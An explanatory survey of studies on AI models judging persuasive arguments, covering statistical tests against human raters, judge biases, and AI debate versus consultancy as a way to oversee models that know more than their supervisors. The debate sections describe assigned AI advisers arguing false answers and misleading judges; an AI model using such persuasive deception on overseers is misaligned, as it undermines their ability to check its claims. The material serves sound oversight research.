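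The seven raters split four to three in favour of the sea-life argument, and the AI judge sided with the three. If the researcher removes one of the four, the other six are split evenly, so the removed rater and the AI judge each match half of them and tie. If she removes one of the three, that rater and the AI judge tie because they gave the same answer. The AI judge therefore gets full credit on this pair, even though it went against the majority. If the vote had been five to two and the AI judge had sided with the two, it would have tied with those two raters and lost to the other five.

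An AI judge can score higher than a rater and still fail the significance test. Suppose a rater judged 100 pairs. The AI judge was closer to the rest of the panel on 22, the rater was closer on 20, and they tied on 58. Ties count for both, so the AI judge scores 0.80 and the rater 0.78. With an allowance of 0.1, the AI judge has to beat 0.68, and the p-value is about 0.03. But if the panel has ten raters, the correction requires a p-value of 0.017 or less, so the AI judge does not beat this rater. With no allowance, the p-value would be about 0.38.

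The size of the allowance can decide whether an AI judge passes. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts' time costs more. They tried different values for four models on ten datasets. Above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly all of them failed. Researchers should fix the allowance in advance. They should set it to zero if they want to know whether the AI judge is better than people, because cost is irrelevant to that question.

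Counting ties in the AI judge's favour can also let a poor judge pass. The experts' majority score for factual consistency was 5 out of 5 for 89% of the summaries in one set. Mistral-v3, which also gave mostly 5s, passed with an advantage probability of 0.87, while most other models scored about 0.45. A program that answered 5 every time would have passed too. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rarer answers. Pairwise tests largely avoid the problem if the arguments are in random order.

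### What the plastics study shows about its AI judge

Bamberger and colleagues applied this test to their 288 raters and 50 pairs of arguments. They couldn't use the winning rate because each rater had judged only ten pairs, too few to show a significant advantage over any one person. They instead reported an advantage probability of 0.841 and concluded that the AI judge was well aligned with human judgement on this topic.

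A judge that always sided with the majority would score 1. A judge that tossed a coin would side with the majority half the time and get full credit. On the other pairs it would still tie with the raters in the minority, who made up about 35% of the raters, so it would score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.67. By the same reasoning, another rater from the same population would score about 0.78. The AI judge's 0.841 is somewhat better than that, but the gap is much smaller than "84%" suggests.

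The AI judge's 72% agreement with the majority isn't directly comparable with the raters' 56% agreement with each other, because a majority vote is a steadier target. To compare like with like, suppose every rater independently sides with the underlying majority with the same probability q. Two raters agree if both side with it or neither does, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.56

which gives q = 0.67. A typical rater would match the majority on 67% of pairs, only five percentage points less than the AI judge.

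This figure is an upper limit because it assumes the same q for every pair. Real pairs differ, and a few lopsided votes raise pairwise agreement much more than they raise the average majority. The actual average majority was 65.2%, so the fair comparison is 72% with 65%, or 36 pairs out of 50 with about 33.

The AI judge and a human rater can also be compared on how often each agrees with another individual rater. The advantage probability implies that the vote averaged roughly 57 to 43 on the 14 pairs where the AI judge missed the majority. Combined with the average majority of 65.2%, this means the AI judge agreed with a randomly chosen rater about 60% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 56% of the time. The AI judge leads by a few points whether the target is the majority or an individual rater.

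With 50 pairs, a lead of this size could easily be luck. The 95% range for the AI judge's agreement with the majority runs from about 58% to 83%, which includes the typical rater's 65%. The range excludes 50%, so the judge was not just guessing. The study would have needed roughly 350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 72% and 65%.

A single rater is also a low standard on a question that divides people this much. If three people voted on each pair, each with a 65% chance of siding with the wider majority, their majority vote would match it about 72% of the time. The AI judge therefore agreed with the wider majority about as often as a vote among three raters would. That would make it useful for ranking thousands of arguments cheaply, but a poor substitute for the full panel of 58. The result covers one model, one topic and one side of that topic.

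Omar and colleagues, including all three creators of the original test, have since designed a version for panels like this one, where different people judge different items. It draws three raters for each item, replaces one at random with the AI judge, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. The test repeats this on many resamples, and the AI judge passes if there is good evidence that the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. In one persuasion dataset, for example, human raters had an alpha of 0.31, so alpha with an AI judge had to stay above about 0.24, but none of the 11 AI judges exceeded 0.18.

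Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when alpha is below 0.2. The test's allowance grows with disagreement among the raters, and in simulations a judge that answered at random could pass once alpha fell below 0.1. The plastics panel's alpha was 0.118. A random judge would not pass at that level in the simulations, but a pass would still mean little because alpha is below 0.2.

### Passing while missing a minority

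Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that copies the majority on every item gets the highest possible advantage probability, 1. That score makes sense if each item has a right answer and dissenting raters are mostly mistaken, but much less sense if the raters represent an audience whose tastes vary.

In the earlier example of ten raters, six always prefer arguments built on statistics and four always prefer personal stories. An AI judge that always picks statistics ties with each of the six and beats each of the four, because most of the other nine raters agree with it. It therefore gets a perfect score, as it does against the majority label. An AI judge that always picks stories gets 0.4, although it matches the preferences of those four raters exactly.

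Omar and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a panel with a larger and a smaller group. AI judges that followed the larger group usually passed, while those that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel.

If researchers know which group each rater belongs to, they can run the test separately within each group. The AI judge that always picks statistics would then fail completely among the four who like stories. Testing within groups requires at least three raters from each group on every item, which is one more reason to assign members of small groups deliberately. Supporters and opponents of an argument's claim are often the most important groups to separate.

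Researchers who lack group labels can use a stricter version of the test, which also fails an AI judge that makes the panel agree too much. Omar and colleagues reason that such a judge hides real variation among people. The stricter version could change many verdicts, because adding the AI judge raised the panel's agreement in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. Omar and colleagues see this as a sign that the judge is better than another rater would be, which is reasonable if the aim is a single best label. A campaign should be more suspicious, because the extra agreement may come from ignoring part of its audience.

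The stricter test still can't show which readers' preferences the judge has missed. For an audience made up of different groups, it may be better to have the AI judge predict what share of each group will prefer each argument, then measure how far its predictions are from the actual votes.

### When forced choices distort the test

Sometimes a rater thinks more than one answer is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine what happens when the rater must still choose only one. They later called the problem *rating indeterminacy*. A person and an AI judge may agree that two answers are acceptable but choose between them in different ways, and the test then records a disagreement.

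Suppose 100 raters compare a short argument with a long one. Thirty think the short one is better, ten think the long one is, and 60 think they are equally good. If those 60 all choose the short argument because it took less effort to read, it wins by 90 to 10. An AI judge that also finds the two equally good but tends to choose longer texts will then look badly wrong, while one that always picks the shorter text, regardless of content, will look excellent.

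If raters could instead tick every answer they considered reasonable, 90 would tick the short argument and 70 the long one, so choosing the long argument would no longer count as a serious mistake. You can't tell this from the 90–10 vote alone, because the vote would be the same if 90 people firmly preferred the short argument.

Guerdan and colleagues illustrated the effect with a dataset of online comments in which one answer combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". They compared five AI judges under different assumptions about what share of the people who gave this answer would also have accepted "toxic". Claude Sonnet 3.5 best reproduced people's decisions about which comments to filter out when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when it was 30% or more. Ranking the judges by agreement with the majority put Claude Sonnet 3.5 first under every assumption, because the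 recorded answers stayed the same.

The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected when raters could give several answers. The 31% figure is the worst case, and none of the tasks involved persuasive arguments, so the usual loss for an argument judge could be much smaller.

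The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" or "both are equally convincing", and to tell raters and the AI judge exactly when to use it. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, judges selected using one rating per item and a complete set of options were as good as those selected using three ratings per item and an incomplete set. If a study has only forced choices, the researchers recommend comparing how often the AI judge gives each answer over repeated runs with how often the raters give it, instead of comparing the two most common answers.

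Bamberger and colleagues did not allow ties in the plastics study. Two raters disagreed 44% of the time, and the data can't show how many of those disagreements were between people who would have accepted either argument.

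## How closely AI judges have matched human raters

Studies have reached very different conclusions about how well AI judges assess arguments that have no correct answer. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 was about as good as an individual voter at picking the more convincing side of an online debate. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) described agreement between AI judges and human annotators of debates as near chance. The two studies used different questions and different panels, so both findings can be correct.

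The table lists the main comparisons, which can't be ranked against one another because they use different measures. For comparison, the last column gives a figure for people or for guessing on the same task.

| What people judged | Human reference | Result for AI judges | Figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 631 debate speeches (Sternlicht and colleagues) | 15 raters per speech | Some agreed with individual raters as well as another rater did | Average agreement between two raters |
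| 13,952 pairs of short arguments (Ocampo and colleagues) | One rater per pair | Best model gave the rater's answer on 52.9% | 46.9% for always answering "A" |
| 833 online debates (Rescala and colleagues) | Majority of at least three votes | GPT-4 matched 60.5% | 60.7% for an individual voter |
| Arguments in 51 debates (de Wynter and Yuan) | Five professional annotators | Weighted kappa from 0.0 to 0.6 | 0.86 among the annotators |
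| Legal arguments by four models (*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*) | Two law graduates | Same favourite as both graduates, different last place | Graduates agreed on 100 of 180 pairs |
| Replies that did or didn't change a view (*Ψ-Bench*) | The poster's own mark | Successful reply scored higher 96% of the time | 50% for guessing |

### Scoring debate speeches

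Sternlicht and colleagues used speeches collected to test Project Debater, IBM's debating system. Expert debaters gave 152 of the 631 speeches, and automated methods produced the rest. Some of these methods combined arguments that people had written, while one used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Raters imagined themselves in the audience at a debate and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each speech was a good opening speech for its side. The AI judges received very similar instructions.

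The researchers first measured the average agreement between pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches. They then replaced one rater in each pair with an AI judge and measured it again. Several models did about as well as the raters they replaced, and Qwen2.5-72B did better. Because most pairs of raters shared few speeches, the researchers also compared each model's ranking of all 631 speeches with the average scores of the 15 raters. The smallest models, those with fewer than 7 billion parameters, consistently did badly.

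Llama-3.1-8B agreed with individual raters better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did, as measured by weighted kappa, but it was worse at ranking the speeches, as measured by rank correlation. Weighted kappa is higher when a judge spreads its scores over the scale as people do, whereas rank correlation doesn't depend on that spread.

Combining several AI judges helped less than combining people does. A group of three weaker models ranked the speeches slightly better than its members did individually, but combining strong models didn't improve the ranking. The strong models may make many of the same errors, which averaging can't remove.

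### Comparing short arguments

Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open-weight models judge which of two arguments was logically, rhetorically or dialectically stronger. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, matched the human rater on 52.9% of pairs. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.493, which the researchers call moderate agreement.

That figure can't be an ordinary kappa, which would be about 0 for random guessing or for always answering "A". On the same measure, random guessing scored 0.286 and always answering "A" scored between 0.41 and 0.44. Raters chose A on about 47% of pairs, B on about 40% and "tie" on the rest. If the model gave each answer about as often as people did, it would agree with them on about 40% of pairs by chance, and its kappa would be only about 0.22.

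The model did somewhat better at ranking arguments. Its Bradley–Terry scores correlated with the human ones at 0.47, compared with 0.10 for a baseline that always answered "A". Each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons, so the human ranking averages out some of the noise in individual choices. The correlation was almost identical for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. Perhaps all three are equally hard to judge, or the model may have given much the same verdicts whichever one it was asked to judge.

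The large models' rankings were much closer to one another than to the human ranking. Rankings from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B correlated at about 0.83, while each correlated with the human ranking at less than 0.48. Chance variation in the human ranking would lower its correlation with any other ranking, so this gap doesn't prove that the models share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's.

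This study had no second rater, so we can't tell how good the model's 52.9% agreement is. In the plastics study, which didn't allow ties, two people agreed on 56% of pairs. Allowing ties creates more ways to disagree, so the model may have done about as well as another person would. But the arguments about plastics may also have been more closely matched, in which case two people would agree more often on the arguments in this study.

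### Picking the winner of a debate

Rescala and colleagues used political debates from debate.org, the site that Durmus and Cardie had studied. Voters had said which side made the more convincing arguments, or that the sides were equal, and the researchers took the majority answer as correct. GPT-4 matched the majority 60.5% of the time and an individual voter 60.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The three other models, all from 2023, did much worse, with GPT-3.5 at 43%, Mistral 7B at 38% and Llama 2 at only 25%.

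GPT-4 may have done better than this comparison suggests. The researchers define the voters' figure in one place as agreement with the majority of all votes and in another as agreement with the remaining votes. Under the first definition, each voter's own vote counted toward the majority, an advantage GPT-4 did not have. If three people chose between two sides by tossing coins, for example, each would match the majority 75% of the time.

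De Wynter and Yuan collected 38 written debates between a person and an AI system and 13 between two AI systems. Five professional annotators, who didn't know that some debaters were AI, picked out the arguments, judged whether the reasons supported them, scored each argument's strength, and named a winner or called a draw. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.86 on the arguments but only 0.41 on the winner.

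Four AI judges then did the same task. Their agreement with the annotators varied greatly between models and criteria. GPT-4o's agreement reached 0.6 on whether the reasons were consistent and relevant, while Phi-3.5's was 0.0 on three criteria, so "near chance" describes the worst results better than the best.

The annotators agreed closely with one another, so inconsistency among them can't explain the low figures for the arguments. They did have an advantage over the models, because they had taken part in a trial round, after which the researchers revised the instructions in response to their comments. The AI judges often reported that a passage gave no reasons, or wasn't an argument, where the annotators had found a well-supported one. If the models applied a different definition of an argument, that alone would lower agreement on several other criteria.

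De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models understood neither the debates nor the task. Disagreement over labels is weak evidence for this, because two competent readers can follow different conventions. The AI judges' inconsistency is better evidence. The annotators chose the debater to whom they had given more points as the winner 73% of the time, but the AI judges did so only 55% of the time on average. However, the researchers asked the models about each criterion separately, which makes contradictions more likely. Phi-3.5 was also almost as consistent as the annotators, at 71%, despite agreeing with them so little.

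### Ranking legal advocates

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, four models wrote arguments for both sides of 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. Twenty AI judge set-ups then decided the cases, and two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments. The AI judges and both graduates found GPT-5.1 the most persuasive advocate. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but one graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro last and the other ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 last. The researchers infer that AI judges respond to some features that human experts don't consider important.

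The evidence for this is thin, because the graduates barely agreed with each other and each advocate appeared in only 90 pairs. The second graduate preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 44% of its comparisons, Gemini 3 Pro in 48% and GPT-4o in 49%, and chance could easily have produced those differences. Together, the graduates chose GPT-4o in 84 of 180 judgements, or 47%. The 95% range is about 39% to 54%, so GPT-4o could be an average advocate or a fairly weak one.

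The graduates and the AI judges also did different tasks. The graduates saw two arguments for the same side and said which was more likely to persuade a judge. The AI judges read arguments for opposing sides and decided the case. An argument can seem stronger than another for the same side and still leave the opponent's best point unanswered. To find out whether AI judges rate arguments differently from the graduates, researchers would need to give them the graduates' 180 pairs.

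AI judges and human raters may differ in how they treat arguments about a law's purpose. The AI judges were less likely to side with a submission that relied mainly on purpose than with one that relied on the law's wording. GPT-4o made purpose its main argument 66% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 36%, which may partly explain why the judges preferred GPT-5.1. But the researchers point out that advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them, so the judges may simply have been rejecting weak cases.

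### Recognising and predicting a change of view

For *Ψ-Bench*, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 read real discussions from ChangeMyView and scored how much each had changed the poster's view. It would score a successful discussion higher than an unsuccessful one 96% of the time. This seems to conflict with Chen, Chen and Li's study, where eight models misjudged 41% to 46% of replies from the same forum.

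The difference probably comes from what the judges could see. The discussions behind the 96% figure appear to have included the poster's last response, which may reveal whether the poster was persuaded. When the researchers removed that response and had a model playing the poster write a new one, the figure fell to 66.9%. It fell further, to 60.5%, when the model had no description of the poster's personality and background.

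DeepSeek-V3.2 can therefore recognise that someone has been persuaded, but the 96% figure doesn't show that it can predict which argument will persuade them. The 66.9% figure is also an imperfect measure of forecasting, since an unrealistic invented response could have misled an accurate judge.

The test on counselling replies avoids this problem because the data included no response from the client. Experts had rated four replies to each of 90 requests for help. In 78% of comparisons between a reply the experts rated highly and one they didn't, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the highly rated reply a better quality score. This is a respectable result for judging professional quality, but the test did not measure whether the replies helped anyone.

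Rescala and colleagues tested forecasting more directly. They gave models and crowdworkers a debate and one voter's age, gender and other characteristics, and asked which position that voter held after reading the debate. GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time and the crowdworkers 39.9%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. An AI judge can thus match people at this task and still be wrong more often than right. Together with Anthropic's failed attempt to reproduce attitude change automatically, these results suggest that forecasting a reader's reaction is harder for AI judges than assessing an argument's quality.

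### Systematic differences between AI judges and people

Stronger models tend to score more harshly than people, but not by the same amount for everything. In the study of debate speeches, Qwen2.5-72B and the human raters both gave the human experts an average of about 4 out of 5. The model gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than the raters did. The gap between the experts and GPT-2 was therefore about 2.5 points in the model's scores, compared with about half a point in the raters' scores. Adding a fixed number of points to the model's scores wouldn't fix this, because its scores for the experts already matched the raters' scores.

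Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models draw sharper distinctions between good and bad work. This fits the results better than their other suggestion, that using 15 raters per speech may have smoothed out extreme human scores. Such smoothing could affect the scores of individual speeches, but it wouldn't raise the average for a whole group of speeches. A developer who used a strong model as a judge to compare two systems could rank them correctly but greatly exaggerate the improvement.

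AI judges may also call draws less often than human raters do. In de Wynter and Yuan's study, the annotators called 24% of debates draws, while no AI judge did so for more than 4%. A judge that never calls a draw could agree with those annotators on at most 76% of debates.

An AI judge's verdict can depend heavily on the order of the arguments. In the legal study, the researchers swapped the order of the two parties and their arguments and asked each AI judge to decide again. The verdict changed in 11% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. Only eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favoured one position, with three preferring the first party and five the second.

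Some of these reversals would have happened even if the order had stayed the same. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the cases without reading any arguments, it gave its usual verdict 92% of the time in one set-up. At that rate, two runs can differ up to 15% of the time, so its 11% of reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time in its most consistent set-up, so two runs should differ at most 6% of the time. Its verdicts changed in 18% of cases, which suggests that order had a real effect.

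An AI judge can also appear to agree with people because it favors whichever argument comes first or second. Two of the models that Ocampo and colleagues tested, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, chose the second argument too often. They still scored between 0.33 and 0.40 on the study's version of kappa, because people chose the second argument in about 40% of pairs. The models' rankings of the arguments were almost unrelated to the human rankings.

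Sternlicht and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI judges favoured longer answers. In the legal study, this preference varied between models, at least when measured by the number of separate arguments each side made. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned on, sided with the advocate who made more arguments 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only 43% to 45% of the time. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people can also find longer messages more persuasive, so an AI judge's preference for length is an error only where it is stronger or weaker than the human panel's.

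Researchers also worry that models favour text they have written themselves. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five AI judges rated these above the human experts' speeches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B were among the five, so a model's preference for its own writing can't be the whole explanation. The judges may have been responding to style, since GPT-4.1's speeches had neat paragraphs and a clear structure, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings. The new speeches may also have been better, but nobody collected human ratings of them.

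The scores in *Ψ-Bench* show no obvious self-preference. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged ten models, including itself, on how well they persuaded simulated people, and it ranked itself eighth. Its score for itself might still be slightly too high. To find out, researchers would need to have people rate the same conversations, then check whether the judge scores its own text higher than they do.

In the debates that de Wynter and Yuan studied, AI judges chose the second debater as the winner 62% of the time on average, compared with 37% for human annotators. The second debater was usually an AI system, so it is hard to separate the effects of speaking order, self-preference and a general preference for AI writing. The researchers avoided using the same models as debaters and judges, but one judge, GPT-4o, came from the same developer as the AI debaters.

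### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the arguments differed in quality. Suppose an AI judge's scores differ from the panel's true average by errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the arguments' quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, the judge's scores will correlate with the panel's true average at 0.89. If that standard deviation is only 0.3 points, the correlation will be 0.51. The debate speeches ranged from GPT-2's output to the work of expert debaters, which made them much easier to rank than several competent arguments for the same plastics ban.

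Agreement also depends on whether the AI is compared with a majority vote or with a single rater, whose choice is less stable. GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 72% of pairs in the plastics study, while Llama-3.3-70B matched single raters on 52.9%, but that difference doesn't mean GPT-5-mini was the better judge. Llama also had to choose among three answers rather than two.

All the AI judges in these comparisons are older than the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent include GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the legal study, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in *Ψ-Bench*. Newer models may well do better, since GPT-4 was 18 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5 on the same online debates. But more capable models don't always match human raters more closely. OpenAI's o3, one of the most advanced models that Sternlicht and colleagues tested, did poorly at ranking speeches,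 and Mistral-7B reproduced the human ranking of short arguments better than Mistral-22B.

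## Judging debates that have a correct answer

When one side of a debate is factually right, researchers can score human and AI judges against the correct answer. The human judges then serve as a comparison group instead of the standard.

Researchers mainly study debates that have a correct answer as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so a judge who couldn't find the answer alone could still tell which debater was right.

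### How debate and consultancy work

A typical debate has five steps:

1. The judge reads a claim, says whether it is true, and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Two AI debaters each argue for the side the researchers have assigned to them.
3. The judge may question either debater.
4. The debaters answer the judge and attack each other's arguments, usually over three rounds.
5. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence again.

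In *consultancy*, a single AI adviser argues for one assigned answer, which is correct in about half the sessions, and the judge can question the adviser. Comparing consultancy with debate shows the effect of having an opponent.

### Judging claims about COVID-19

Salman Rahman and colleagues tested both formats in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They surveyed 650 people on Prolific and selected 68. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

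The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser. It could cite reliable and unreliable web sources, which the judges couldn't open. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each format.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
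|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so final accuracy was higher after debate than after consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. The researchers conclude from these gaps that debate helped mainstream judges most, but the difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.13 in a model that allows for repeated judgements by the same person).

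The result for consultancy also depends on how often the adviser is right. Judges were correct in 84% of sessions where the adviser argued for the right answer and 37% of sessions where it argued for a wrong one. At those rates, an adviser who was right more than about 70% of the time would have led to more accurate verdicts than debate did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that consultancy can look artificially weak when the adviser has to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse.

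All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their initial accuracy was only 1.8 points higher, so they didn't know much more about the claims, but careful readers may benefit more from any set of arguments. Comparing the same 51 people's consultancy sessions with their debates would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice. These judges also did about nine debates each, so the 448 sessions provide less information than sessions with 448 different people would.

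### Judging unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed each person only one debate or consultancy session. They analysed 507 people's decisions about ten scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. Judges questioned the adviser but only read the debates, so the formats differed in whether judges took part as well as in whether the AI had an opponent.

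Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or haven't developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific ones: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded exploratory research, which it later judged unviable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to choose the second, which is false.

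About half the participants in each condition held the correct general belief. Where the split was uneven, the researchers randomly dropped people from the larger group. This balance lets researchers measure both how often debate corrects people and how often it misleads them. Recruiting by opposing views doesn't guarantee this. The mainstream and sceptical judges in the COVID-19 study started with nearly the same accuracy, so their general views did little to predict who was right on a particular claim. In the group Carro and colleagues used for their main debate result, people with the correct general belief started at 61.7% accuracy and the others at 20.0%.

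In that group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group of 80, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

### How much of the gain was luck

The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing and ten points below the consultancy group. Some of that was probably bad luck. Bad luck doesn't usually repeat, so an unlucky group tends to do better the next time, even if it learns nothing in between. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

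Regression to the mean could explain roughly a quarter of the gain in accuracy. Of the 92 people, 54 started out wrong and 38 right. Nineteen switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, which raised accuracy by 16 points. If those 23 switches had nothing to do with the truth, about 13 or 14 would have been corrections, and accuracy would have risen by about 4 points. Random switching would produce at least 19 corrections only about once in 70 tries.

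Two other groups read debates and answered the same question again before discussing it. They started at 52.0% and 50.5% accuracy, so an unluckily low starting score did not inflate their gains of 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Ten points is therefore a better estimate of the effect of debate than 16, and it is closer to the 7 points in the COVID-19 study.

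The comparison with consultancy is less certain. The main debate group scored 8.9 points higher than the consultancy group, but because the groups were so small, the 95% range runs from about 6 points lower to 24 points higher.

Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different claim on the same topic after the debate. If the topic was supersonic aircraft, for example, they could ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first claim before the debate and 58.4% on the new claim afterwards. The researchers suggest that the benefit of the debate carried over to the new claim, but 58.4% is not significantly better than guessing.

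### Keeping right answers

The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. We can use the published percentages to count how many wrong answers judges corrected and how many right ones they abandoned.

| Study and format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
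| Carro and colleagues, debate (three groups) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

In both studies, people corrected their mistakes at least as often after consultancy as after debate. They were more accurate after debate because they were much less likely to give up a right answer. This makes sense if people tend to follow a confident adviser. An adviser who is right half the time will correct many errors but cause about as many new ones. In a debate, the adviser's opponent gives people who already have the right answer some reasons to keep it.

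Consultancy also made people overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy.

Debate doesn't protect people from every kind of misleading argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), biases built into the arguments affected human judges no matter what kind of evidence they based their verdicts on.

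### AI judges with human profiles

Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges decide COVID-19 debates. GPT-4o without a profile was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. The researchers then gave it the profile of a real participant, including age, education, politics and answers to questions about COVID-19. Its accuracy was 77.3% when the debaters couldn't see the profile and 78.5% when they could.

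It is odd that adopting a person's views would help, since half of the human judges were sceptics. A difference in instructions may partly explain it. AI judges with profiles were also told to treat a point as verified only if it came with its source, and to challenge claims without proper citations. Those without profiles were only asked to consider how well the debaters used their sources. Testing the stricter rules without a profile would show whether the rules help on their own.

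These judges also show why agreement with people is a poor measure when the truth is known. GPT-4o was eight or nine points more accurate with a profile than without one, but it agreed with the human judges slightly less often, on 66.1% of debates rather than 67.9%. A researcher who looked only at agreement would have missed the improvement and might have chosen the less accurate judge.

### Why most AI judges seemed to gain little

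Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges without assigning them any belief. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. But all five models started at about 85% accuracy or higher, while people started near 50%.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
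|---|---|---|---|
| People (three groups) | 48.5% → 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 43% | 0% |

A judge who is usually right has more correct answers to lose than errors to fix. If people had started at 85% accuracy and changed their answers at the same rates as before, they would have corrected 35% of the 15% they got wrong and abandoned 16% of the 85% they got right. Their accuracy would have fallen to about 77%, slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

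The rates for people and models aren't perfectly comparable. Many of the people's first answers were guesses, which are easy to give up, and the few questions a strong model gets wrong may be especially hard. Each model's correction rate is also based on only 14 to 30 wrong answers. Still, every commercial model kept its right answers more often than people did, so the change in accuracy alone is weak evidence that these models judge debates worse than people.

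Without assigned beliefs, the three small open-weight models all became much less accurate. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each lost about ten points. Much of the drop came from a preference for whichever argument they read first. Llama was right in 83.3% of debates when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Averaging the two orders gives a fair overall score, but it can make a judge with a strong order bias look as though the arguments confused it.

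### AI judges told what to believe

Carro and colleagues told AI judges what to believe, giving half the true general statement and half the false one, so that as many started out wrong as right. The judges given the false statement then differed widely in how they responded to debate.

| Judge with a false general belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (three groups) | 28.0% | 44.1% |
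| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The drop in Claude Sonnet 4's score could be due to chance, but the drop in GPT-5.2's score is too large for that. GPT-5.2 answered correctly about 85% of the time when it wasn't told what to believe, so its low starting score is mostly a result of following the prompt. After the debate, it may have used the false side's arguments to play its assigned role better. Its drop is therefore weak evidence that debate entrenches false beliefs in some models.

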